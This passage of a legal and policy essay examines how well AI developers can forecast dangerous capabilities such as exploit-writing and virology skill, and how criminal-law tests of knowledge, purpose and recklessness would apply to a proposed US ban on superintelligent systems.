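People can consider things that a trend line leaves out, such as a promising new method. For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how well people predict events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) about AI and epidemics. Its summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives their predictions and an early result.

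In one question, the institute asked when an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about solving practical laboratory problems, developed with 57 virologists. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late.

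*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the test. The experts were badly wrong about when AI would gain an ability they thought could make such an epidemic five times as likely.

The institute thinks models had probably passed another of its milestones, on long written questions about biological threats. The experts underestimated the models in both cases. Since models passed the milestones within months of the survey, the experts were probably wrong about what existing models could do, as well as about how fast new ones would improve. A developer that tests its own models privately should be less likely to misjudge what its existing models can do.

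This is also only one clear result on one multiple-choice test, and most of the study's other forecasts concern events that have not happened yet. The result is good evidence that a particular ability can arrive much earlier than informed people expect, but much weaker evidence that this usually happens or that the error will always be as large as five years.

Other mistaken forecasts also tended to be too late or too low. The best scores in mathematics rose above their old boundary, the forecasts for one agent test were too low, and Fable 5.2 beat the trend. Some forecasts erred the other way. For example, one based on two small models greatly overestimated a larger model's score in a mathematics competition. Abilities that arrive earlier than forecast also attract more attention than those that arrive later. Still, a developer that relied on past forecasts would have had more reason to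 expect a dangerous ability to arrive early than late.

### How Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking

Outside experts have less information to predict from than developers, who know their own plans. The clearest recent example of a dangerous ability growing quickly inside a company is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes how well the model can write exploits, which are programs or inputs that turn a software flaw into an attack.

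The company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases. Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

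Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The skills that help a model repair a flaw also help it exploit one, so a company that tries to improve a model's programming may also make it better at hacking.

Anthropic might still have been able to expect this result. The statement covers only whether it trained the model for the skill, not whether it expected the model to gain it. Anthropic was deliberately improving the underlying skills, and it knew from its own tests that Opus 4.6 could find serious flaws and had occasionally exploited them.

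A second experiment gives a better idea of how much warning there was. The researchers had each model attack about 1,000 open-source projects through some 7,000 entry points. They graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale, from a basic crash (level 1) to one that gives the attacker complete control over what the program does (level 5). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

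The new model did a little over twice as well as the old ones at the lowest levels, and reached the highest level ten times when the old ones had never reached it. This resembles the tests in which whole answers suddenly become correct while the number of mistakes falls gradually. A developer who tracked the smaller crashes could see that its models were becoming capable attackers, but would have found it hard to tell from those results that the next one would take complete control of a program.

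Outside testers also found a mixture of steady and sudden progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with several steps. It describes the model as a step up in a field that was already advancing rapidly. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) call this advance a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Anyone following the trend would have expected the model to be better at hacking, but probably not so much better at writing exploits.

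### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking data

If hacking skill comes largely from general improvement, removing material about hacking from the training data should reduce the skill without eliminating it. The Chinese company Moonshot did something close to this experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers people need to run or modify it on their own computers. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company limited the model's hacking abilities amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks.

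*Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to keep the model's general programming skills. Moonshot then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the score of the model's predecessor.

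| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the hacking data removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without this precaution | 90.5% |

Removing the data cut the new model's gain over its predecessor from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth, so an attacker would still have a far more capable tool than before. The precaution had a larger effect on the failure rate, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%.

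The result supports Carlini and colleagues' explanation for Mythos Preview, but it is not conclusive. Some hacking material may have survived the filter, and a model can learn much of what an attacker needs to know from ordinary programming data. Moonshot also ran the test itself, and a single comparison cannot show whether the filter would work equally well on a larger model or on other dangerous skills.

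A developer could reasonably have expected that less hacking data would make the model weaker at hacking, and it did. But the developer could still have misjudged the size of the effect. One who assumed that removing the data would keep the new model near its predecessor's level would have been wrong by almost 50 points.

Moonshot had to filter the data before training, so it must have already thought that the data could make its model more dangerous. InternetUA quotes the company as wanting to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of hacking ability. A developer can make that judgement about risk without knowing what the model will score.

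### Anthropic's declaration about models it had not finished

Companies also publish expectations about their future models. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that helps with research enough to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban a similar ability.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's position changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November 2026, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

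The day before, the company had published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for its new Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

METR's estimate fits this distinction fairly well, because if AI caused only part of the increase, AI alone has not yet doubled the pace. A small further gain could change that, and a company with detailed data on its own research is well placed to foresee it.

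However, the declaration is hard to score as a forecast because Anthropic names no future model, date or probability in the passage Zinner quotes. If the next model fell short, the company could reasonably say it had meant a later one. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding results was much easier to check because it concerned one test and one training run.

The declaration is still important evidence of what a developer believes before training a model. It shows that a company can expect its research programme to produce a broad and potentially dangerous ability while being unsure whether its newest model already has it. The same documents could later help prove what the company knew or was aware of.

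### From a general level to a particular skill

It can be misleading to combine these methods by forecasting a model's general level and inferring its particular skills from that. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is an example. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it came close to leading Western models, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on popular benchmarks. Someone who knew only those results would have expected it to be nearly as good at hacking as those models.

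The British institute, UK AISI, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards a complete exploit. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models and could not manage the hardest levels. It suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, may explain the gap. Kimi K3 was also well behind in mathematics.

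The lag was too short to be reassuring. About three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% in Moonshot's own test, even with the hacking data removed. Forecasting Kimi K3's hacking skill from its general level would have produced an overestimate. Its weakness in hacking could then have led forecasters to badly underestimate its successor.

Zhang and colleagues found a possible reason why general ability is easier to forecast. When they reduced their six benchmarks to a few combined scores, only the first rose clearly with training compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the other scores generally rose too, though less consistently. More compute therefore makes a model better overall, but its particular strengths depend more on the data and post-training.

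Of the predictions whose results are known, those about the general level of models have held up best. Trends have usually been right to within a few months of progress, at least over short periods. Even specialists can be wrong by years about when models will gain a particular ability, as the virology forecast shows. The most successful forecast of a particular skill in a particular training run is still OpenAI's for GPT-4, which concerned short programs that smaller models could already sometimes write. Developers have had good reason to expect the next model to be better at hacking, but the size of the improvement has been much harder to predict.

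## Could a developer know in advance?

If a law punishes only those who knowingly build a forbidden system, the prosecutor has to prove that the developer was nearly certain before the training run that it would produce one. The developer's forecasts, together with everything else it had learned by then, would usually not make it that certain. The main exception is an ability that an earlier model already had. But a developer that is trying to build the forbidden system can be guilty even when success is unlikely.

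### Two tests for knowledge

Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person knowingly causes a result only if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it, but they know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), the official edition, lists 34 states whose new criminal codes the Code had influenced. Congress has never adopted the Code, so federal judges interpreting a ban like the Sanders–Casar bill could use the Code's definitions but would not have to.

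If an offence uses the word "knowingly" once without limiting it to particular elements, the Code applies it to every element. A ban on "knowingly developing a system that can disable a power grid" would therefore require the developer to know that the system has this ability, as well as that they are training it.

The Code relaxes the test for knowledge that a particular fact exists. The accused need only have been aware of a high probability that it existed, unless he actually believed that it did not. Suppose a man buys a crate of new phones from a stranger in a car park for a tenth of their usual price. If he thinks they are very probably stolen, then under the Code he knows that they are, even though nobody has told him.

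This rule concerns facts that already exist, such as whether the phones were stolen when the man paid for them. A planned model has no abilities yet. A developer that expected an 80% chance of a forbidden ability might count as knowing about it if the rule also covered forecasts, but would not if the law required practical certainty. Under New Jersey's version of the Code, in Justia's *2020 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2020), awareness of a high probability is enough for the nature of the accused's conduct and for circumstances, but a result requires practical certainty.

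### Whether a future capability is a result or a circumstance

A prosecutor would want the court to treat the capability as a circumstance rather than a consequence. The offence is to develop a system with a certain capability, and that capability looks like a feature of the system, much as being stolen is a feature of the phone when someone is charged with handling stolen goods. When the police arrest a chemist for making an illegal drug, lawyers usually discuss whether he knew what he was making, and seldom describe the drug as a consequence of his actions. The prosecutor could add that a system has not been developed until it exists, and by then it has its capabilities.

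A bolder version of the argument is that the outcome is already a fact before the run, but this would make almost every result an existing fact, so the stricter test would hardly ever apply. The reasoning is that once the developer has fixed the data, the code and the random seed, the computer's operations are determined, so the model's abilities are like the contents of a locked suitcase. But a time bomb's mechanism also determines whether it will go off, and a death in the explosion is plainly a result.

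The defence would reply that training causes the capability in the ordinary sense, because the capability would not exist without the run. It could also point to the Code's wording, under which a person is aware of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists. At the start of a run, the system that the circumstance would describe does not yet exist. American courts also tend to favour the accused when a criminal statute remains ambiguous.

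The defence has the better argument about the decision to start a run, so practical certainty is the likelier test there. A person who deploys a finished model, or continues a run after a revealing test, is deciding about something that already exists, so the less demanding test could apply. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* defines purpose and knowledge separately for results and circumstances, but such drafting doesn't settle whether a capability is a result or a circumstance. Legislators would have to specify which in the offence itself.

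If the capability counts as a result, section 2.03 of the Code also applies when the outcome differs from what the accused expected. Suppose the law forbids both the ability to design a pathogen and the ability to disable a power grid. A developer is practically certain that its model will have the first ability, but the model turns out to be poor at biology and able to disable a power grid. The developer knowingly caused this second ability only if it involves "the same kind of injury or harm" as the first and is not too remote or accidental. A prosecutor could argue that both are abilities to kill large numbers of people, while the defence would argue that they are unrelated skills. This situation could easily arise, because developers can forecast a model's general level of ability better than its particular strengths.

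### Which features the developer must know about

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), officers found a rifle in Harold Staples's home that someone had altered to fire automatically, which legally made it a machine gun. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it. The statute did not mention a mental state, but the US Supreme Court held that the prosecutor had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. The Sanders–Casar bill would allow 20 years, so if its final text omitted the mental state, a court would probably still require one.

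*Rehaif v. United States* (2019) concerned the status of the person rather than the features of the gun. Hamid Rehaif came to the country as a student and lost his right to stay after his university dismissed him. He then fired guns at a shooting range. The court held that the prosecutor had to prove he knew both that he had a gun and that he was in the country unlawfully, because his status made otherwise innocent conduct a crime. The capability has the same role in a ban on dangerous systems, because training a large model would otherwise be an ordinary business activity.

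*McFadden v. United States* (2015) concerned a man who sold "bath salts", stimulants that chemically resembled banned drugs. The Supreme Court described two ways to prove knowledge. A seller might know that the law controls a substance without knowing which substance it is, or he might know the features that bring it under the law without knowing that the law covers it. By analogy, an executive who is certain that a planned model will be an illegal superintelligence would have the required knowledge even if he did not understand the tests. So would an engineer who is certain that the model will automate AI research but has never read the statute.

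The rifle, immigration status and drug in these three cases already existed when the accused acted. The decisions therefore help establish what a developer would have to know, but give little guidance on how certain the developer must be about a system that does not exist yet.

The Sanders–Casar ban has two levels, one for superintelligence and one for "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to automate AI research. Suppose a developer is certain that its model will have a precursor characteristic but does not expect superintelligence, and the model turns out to be superintelligent. Under section 2.04 of the *Model Penal Code*, this mistake is no defence, because the developer would still have committed an offence had it been right. But a court could convict it only at the grade of the offence it thought it was committing. Developers can predict precursors much more confidently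 than superintelligence, so if the law punished the two differently, many convictions might be for the lesser offence.

### A forecast near the legal line

Suppose a law forbids building any system that scores 50 points or more out of 100 on a hacking test. Before a run, the developer forecasts the new model's score. Its errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the standard deviation measures how widely they spread. About two-thirds of actual scores fall within one standard deviation of the forecast. The chance that the model will cross the line is

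P = Φ((forecast − 50) / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre.

| Forecast | Standard deviation | Position of the forecast | Chance of scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10 | 0.8 standard deviations below the line | 21% |
| 42 | 3 | 2.7 below | 0.4% |
| 60 | 10 | 1 above | 84% |
| 60 | 3 | 3.3 above | More than 99.9% |
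| 70 | 10 | 2 above | 98% |

A developer that forecasts 60 with a standard deviation of 10 expects to break the law, but there is about a one in six chance that the model will be legal, which is too much doubt for practical certainty. A forecast two standard deviations above the line reduces that chance to about 2%. The Code sets no percentage for practical certainty, and some judges might require even less doubt. For recklessness, the question is whether the 21% chance in the first row is a substantial risk.

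These figures can be compared with the forecasting errors that researchers have measured, if those errors also follow a bell curve. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a median error of 21 points for ordinary forecasts on mathematics and expert-knowledge tests, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 31. A forecast two standard deviations above the line would then be 112 points on a 100-point test, so no forecast could amount to knowledge. With their hints, the median error fell to 4.3 points, and a forecast of about 63 would be enough. Krajewski and colleagues had an average error of about 2 points when forecasting familiar benchmarks over small increases in compute. With errors that small, a forecast of about 55 would be enough, though neither team was forecasting a dangerous ability.

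The bell curve also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. If a developer's past forecasts had been 5 points too low on average, it should treat a forecast of 42 as 47. With a standard deviation of 10, that would raise the chance of crossing the threshold from 21% to 38%. For some abilities the curve may have the wrong shape, because Zhao and colleagues found that copies of a model with different random seeds may either have the ability or mostly lack it. If three in ten copies fail to acquire an ability, a forecaster cannot justify putting the chance of acquiring it above 70%, however good the data.

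Knowledge is much easier to prove when an earlier model already had the banned capability. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, for example, could occasionally exploit flaws in Firefox. If the law had banned any model that could ever do this, the company could hardly have doubted that a successor with better programming skills would be able to do it too. It had much less reason to be certain that the successor would gain complete control of a program, which Opus 4.6 had never done in the company's test on open-source projects. But any earlier model with the banned capability would itself have been illegal, so the first illegal model is the hardest to prosecute as a knowing violation, although it may be the one legislators most want to prevent.

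A company can also be more certain about its research programme than about any one run. If it plans ten runs, each with an independent 21% chance of crossing the line, the chance that at least one will is about 91%. With twenty runs it is about 99%. But a charge would normally concern a particular system, and the company gave that system only a 21% chance. A railway company may be practically certain that somebody will eventually die at one of its crossings, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing that person. Anthropic's November declaration is similarly general, because it was about the pace of the company's research and named no model.

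Even a forecast that gave the outcome a 98% chance would not prove the case on its own. The prosecutor must convince the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the people who started the run were practically certain of the outcome. Those people may not have read the forecast, or may have sincerely thought it was wrong. The jury can disbelieve them if they say so, and their doubts would be less plausible if past forecasts had been accurate.

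### Developers that would rather not forecast

A law that requires proof of a developer's knowledge may reward developers for not finding out what their models will be able to do. A developer that forecasts a score of 70, with a standard deviation of 10, has a written record that is close to proof of its guilt, while a competitor that starts an identical run without a forecast has no comparable record.

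The doctrine of willful blindness is only a partial answer. The Supreme Court set out its requirements in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately act to avoid learning of it. It rejected a looser test based on indifference to a known risk, to keep willful blindness separate from recklessness.

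A developer that simply doesn't make a forecast would rarely meet both requirements. It may have no firm belief about the answer, and if it has never forecast hacking scores, it has not acted to avoid a forecast. The case would be stronger if managers cancelled a routine forecast after seeing worrying results from small models. The closest parallel to Pentalpha would be a developer that commissions a forecast but withholds the small-model results from the forecaster. The *Model Penal Code*'s "high probability" rule does not require deliberate avoidance, but it also applies only to existing facts.

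Even a developer that deliberately avoided making a forecast would have a good defence, because the forecast could only have given it a probability. If the forecast had been 84%, a developer that made it would not have been practically certain, so it would be strange to find that a developer that avoided it was. Willful blindness applies more naturally to facts the developer could have discovered, such as how well its small models performed or, once the run was under way, what a checkpoint could do.

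A developer's incentive to avoid forecasting also depends on what it expects to find. A forecast of 42 with a standard deviation of 3 would be excellent evidence for the defence. A developer that already suspects a bad result has the strongest incentive to avoid forecasting, and is also the most vulnerable to a charge of willful blindness if it does.

Developers would not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run without forecasting its loss and the skills that customers pay for. They have less need to forecast whether the model will be able to design pathogens, so a company could keep the forecasts that save it money and drop the ones about danger.

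Prosecutors can also use internal messages, the results of earlier models and the precautions a company took, such as Moonshot's removal of hacking data. But if they relied heavily on precautions as evidence, companies might take fewer. None of this obliges a developer to look for a danger it does not already suspect. To create that duty, legislators would have to require forecasts or base liability on a mental state that a developer's ignorance does not so easily rule out.

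### Building the forbidden system on purpose

Purpose depends on what the accused is trying to do, so it requires no minimum chance of success. A sniper who fires at a man a mile away means to kill him even if he expects to miss nine times out of ten. Similarly, a developer trying to build a superintelligence acts with that purpose whether its forecasters put the chance of success at 90% or 5%.

If the run fails, the charge would be attempt, for which a purposeful "substantial step" towards the crime is enough. Section 5.01 of the Code also covers someone who has done everything he thinks necessary and believes the forbidden result will follow. A developer that built nothing illegal could therefore be guilty of attempt if it was sure its model would score 70 on the hacking test and completed the training, but the model scored 48.

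The American Law Institute's reporters explain in their notes that impossibility is no defence, because liability depends on the situation as the accused believed it to be. A laboratory could not escape liability by proving that its design would never have worked. But under section 5.05, a judge can reduce the grade of the offence if the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the person was a public danger. In extreme cases, the judge can dismiss the prosecution. A student who tried to build a superintelligence on a laptop would presumably benefit from this rule.

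Whether capability is a result or a circumstance also affects liability for attempt. For an attempt, the Code requires purpose or belief about results, but for circumstances it requires only the mental state that the completed crime would require. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report 7* likewise requires intent to cause any result, which means either consciously desiring it or believing it is practically certain. If a law punished reckless development and a court treated capability as a circumstance, a developer that recklessly risked exceeding the capability threshold could be guilty of attempt even if its model stayed below it. Many ambitious but harmless runs might become crimes, which is another reason to treat capability as a result.

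Several companies have announced aims close to the bill's first definition of superintelligence. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to trying to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. The promise of safety would make little difference under the first definition, which concerns the system's capability. The second definition, a system able to disempower humanity, matches these aims much less closely, since no leading company says it wants to build one.

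The precursor characteristics differ in the same way. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automating AI research is on the bill's list, so a prosecutor would have good evidence of purpose. Developers generally try to prevent some of the other abilities on the list, such as deceiving humans. Anthropic attributes the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview to general improvements. For skills like these, and for abilities that developers try to prevent, a prosecutor would need to prove knowledge or a lesser mental state.

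A public aim alone does not prove an attempt. The prosecutor must identify a substantial step, and under the Code the step must be "strongly corroborative" of the criminal purpose. Buying chips would rarely qualify, because chips have many lawful uses. A training run for an ordinary commercial model might not qualify either, even at a company that hopes to build superintelligence one day. An internal plan that named superintelligence as the target of a particular run would be far better evidence than a slogan. Statements made before the ban would carry less weight, because the aim was lawful then and the company may have abandoned it.

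Companies may say they would build a superintelligence only under certain conditions. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development. Under the Code, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. "Only if the law allows it" clearly removes that harm, but "only if we can control it" is harder to judge. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Sanders as worrying that such a system "could act independently of human control". If loss of control is the harm, a sincere condition of control might be a defence. But the summary by Sanders and Casar makes no exception for a superintelligence that its developer can control, so a court would probably treat the system's existence as the harm.

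A company that has begun an attempt can still escape liability by abandoning it completely and voluntarily. Under the Code, abandonment is not voluntary if the company stops because the risk of detection has increased, and it is not complete if the company is postponing the project until a better time. A laboratory that suspended a forbidden run while inspectors were in the building would meet neither requirement.

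Purpose also matters for those who help a developer, such as a company that rents out computers. Just Security explains that aiding a crime generally requires intending to further it, not just knowing about it. The guide contrasts Backpage with FedEx. Managers of the Backpage website edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on how to get past its moderators, which led to several convictions by jury or guilty plea. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it treated them like other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A cloud provider would look more like FedEx if it sold a laboratory its standard service, and more like Backpage if it helped the laboratory disguise the size of its training run.

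### When nobody in the company knows everything

In practice, no single person deciding on a large training run has all the relevant information. Suppose a company's forecaster uses the old training data to predict a hacking score of 42, with a standard deviation of 3, and calculates a 0.4% chance of crossing the 50-point line. A data engineer has found that a new data set adds about 20 points, with a standard deviation of 4, but has not seen the forecast. An executive who has seen neither figure approves a run with the new data. No one has combined the two estimates. The combined forecast is 62 and, if the two errors are independent, its standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the chance of crossing the line is about 99%.

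American law makes it fairly easy to attribute an employee's crime to a company. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes the rule of *respondeat superior*, under which a corporation is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. If an engineer had seen the forecast, added up the figures and started the run, the law would attribute the engineer's knowledge to the company. The rule does not obviously help prosecutors when no employee has put the facts together.

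In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the courts went further and treated a bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them, even if each had only part of the information. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury to combine the employees' knowledge. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work and should not escape liability by dividing their knowledge as well.

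Critics object that this gives a company a state of mind that nobody in it had. In their view, poor communication may be careless, but adding up what different people know treats that carelessness as knowledge. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that the bank's case is better understood as willful blindness. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the collective approach in a civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor. The court was concerned that a plaintiff could prove a guilty state of mind by combining innocent facts known to people who had never been in contact.

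The approach works even less well for forecasts than for bank withdrawals. The bank's employees had separate facts about the law and the transactions, which together made the duty to report fairly obvious. In the AI example, someone would have to combine two uncertain estimates and judge whether the data set's effect on small models would carry over to a large one. If a court attributed the 99% to the company, it would be attributing to it a conclusion that nobody had reached. The case for doing so would be stronger if managers had kept the forecaster and engineer apart so that neither could reach that conclusion.

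English law starts from a narrower rule. Courts traditionally looked for the guilty mind in the few people who directed the company, and Parliament has recently widened the group. Under the current test, as Slabe describes it, a senior manager must have acted within the scope of their authority and with the required mental state, so a prosecutor could not simply combine what the forecaster and the engineer knew. If the head of research had received and understood both figures before starting the run, the company would face a much greater risk of liability. The test gives companies a reason to withhold worrying forecasts from senior staff, although a manager who arranged that deliberately might be willfully blind.

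AI systems now do some of this work themselves, which creates another gap. Suppose an AI agent calculates the 99% figure and saves it in a log that no employee reads. Slabe points out that the American and English rules both depend on a human with a guilty mind, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from it, and would infer the company's mental state from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe doubts that prosecutors could easily prove such a pattern, and a single unread forecast would not be one.

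Collective knowledge would help a prosecutor only against the company. To imprison an executive for knowingly building a forbidden system, the prosecutor would have to prove what that executive personally knew. In the example, the executive had seen neither figure, so that charge would fail even if the court held that the company knew.

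## Could a developer be reckless or negligent?

Recklessness covers a developer who knows it might build a forbidden system but is not practically certain that it will, and negligence covers one who should have seen the risk but did not. In the hacking-test example, a forecast of 42 points with a standard deviation of 10 gave a 21% chance of reaching the legal threshold of 50. That chance is far too low for knowledge, but it may be enough for recklessness.

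Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. The risk can be that something exists or that it will result from his conduct. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor therefore doesn't have to establish whether a future capability is a circumstance or a result.

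Recklessness is also enough by default under the Code when a statute names no mental state for an element. But *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (Simons, 2003) cites a count of only eleven states that adopted this default, and in *Staples* the US Supreme Court read a federal statute that named no mental state as requiring knowledge. Legislators who want to punish reckless development would be wise to specify recklessness in the statute.

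### Awareness of the risk

The leading English case on recklessness, *R v G* (2003), concerned two boys aged 11 and 12 who set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire caused about £1 million of damage. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, both sides agreed at the trial that neither boy had appreciated any risk of the fire spreading. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that they were not reckless, however obvious the danger would have been to an adult. Under the resulting test, as set out in the Crown Prosecution Service's guide for prosecutors, *Criminal Damage*, the accused must have been aware of a risk, and taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances they knew about.

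Engineers at an AI company will find it harder than children would to persuade a court that they saw no danger. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court explained that a jury may infer awareness of a risk from a person's training and experience, or from what a reasonable person with the same background would have understood. These inferences are only a way of proving what the accused actually thought, so a jury that believes an engineer missed an obvious risk cannot convict the engineer of recklessness.

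A harder case is someone who sees a risk but thinks it is tiny. Simons gives the example of a speeding driver who is supremely confident of avoiding a collision, and finds that American courts have disagreed about such people. In New York, a man who believed he had special powers stuck three knives and a hatchet into another man's chest, expecting no harm. The state's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him only of negligent homicide. A Texas court upheld a reckless manslaughter conviction after a "quick-draw" game with a loaded gun, apparently without caring whether the accused had thought the danger minimal.

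Similarly, an executive might read the 21% forecast but sincerely believe the chance is one in a thousand. Simons thinks the accused probably has to recognise that the risk is substantial, not merely know the facts that make it so. On that view, the executive might be guilty only of negligence, although a jury could doubt the sincerity of someone who stood to make a great deal of money.

### When a risk is substantial

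Nathan Hall, a former ski racer, was skiing down Vail mountain after his shift as a lift operator when he flew off a bump, hit another skier and killed him. A detective who had worked in the county for eleven years knew of only two other fatal collisions on the mountain. A county court dismissed the manslaughter charge because it thought his skiing had not been dangerous enough. A district court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that death had to be "at least more likely than not".

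The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that test. A risk can be substantial when its probability is "well below fifty percent", and a court must weigh the probability together with the size of the harm. The judges gave the example of someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is plainly substantial. A fairly high chance of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk.

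This ruling established only that Hall should stand trial. A jury later convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, according to the Colorado Court of Appeals' *People v. Hall* (2002). He received 90 days in jail and three years' probation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. Recklessness and criminal negligence require the same kind of risk, so the jury was probably not convinced that he was aware of it.

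Simons points out that the Code leaves open whether a "substantial" risk must meet a fixed minimum. The minimum might be 5%, for example, whatever the harm, or it might vary with the harm, so that a 1% risk of death is substantial but a risk of injury must reach 10%. A developer's 21% risk of crossing a capability line would probably qualify on either reading. If the same forecast had a standard deviation of 3, the risk would be 0.4%, which would qualify only if the harm were very serious or the developer had no good reason to take that risk.

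Other legal systems set different minimums. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* compares the tests, mostly as courts apply them to violent offences. The last column shows how each test applies to the 21% forecast.

| Place | What the accused must have foreseen | Would 21% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| England | A risk that was unreasonable to take | Yes, if taking it was unreasonable |
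| New South Wales (offences other than murder) | A possibility | Yes |
| Australian federal law | A substantial risk that was unjustifiable to take | Probably, if unjustified |
| Canada | A likelihood | Doubtful |
| Victoria | A probability, meaning that the result was likely | Doubtful |

In Victoria, knowing that something "might" happen isn't enough for recklessness. But a guide to the Australian federal code, quoted by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, says that "likely" and "probable" need not mean more likely than not, so even the last two answers are open to argument.

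The offence also determines which probability matters. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 21% chance that the system will have a forbidden capability, a 5% chance that somebody would then steal the model, and a 10% chance that the thief would kill someone with it. The chance of a death by that route is about 0.1%. On a charge of reckless manslaughter, the prosecutor would have to argue that a 0.1% risk was substantial. On a charge of recklessly building a forbidden system, the relevant risk is 21%, because the offence is complete once the system has the capability.

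### Why uncertainty can help the prosecution

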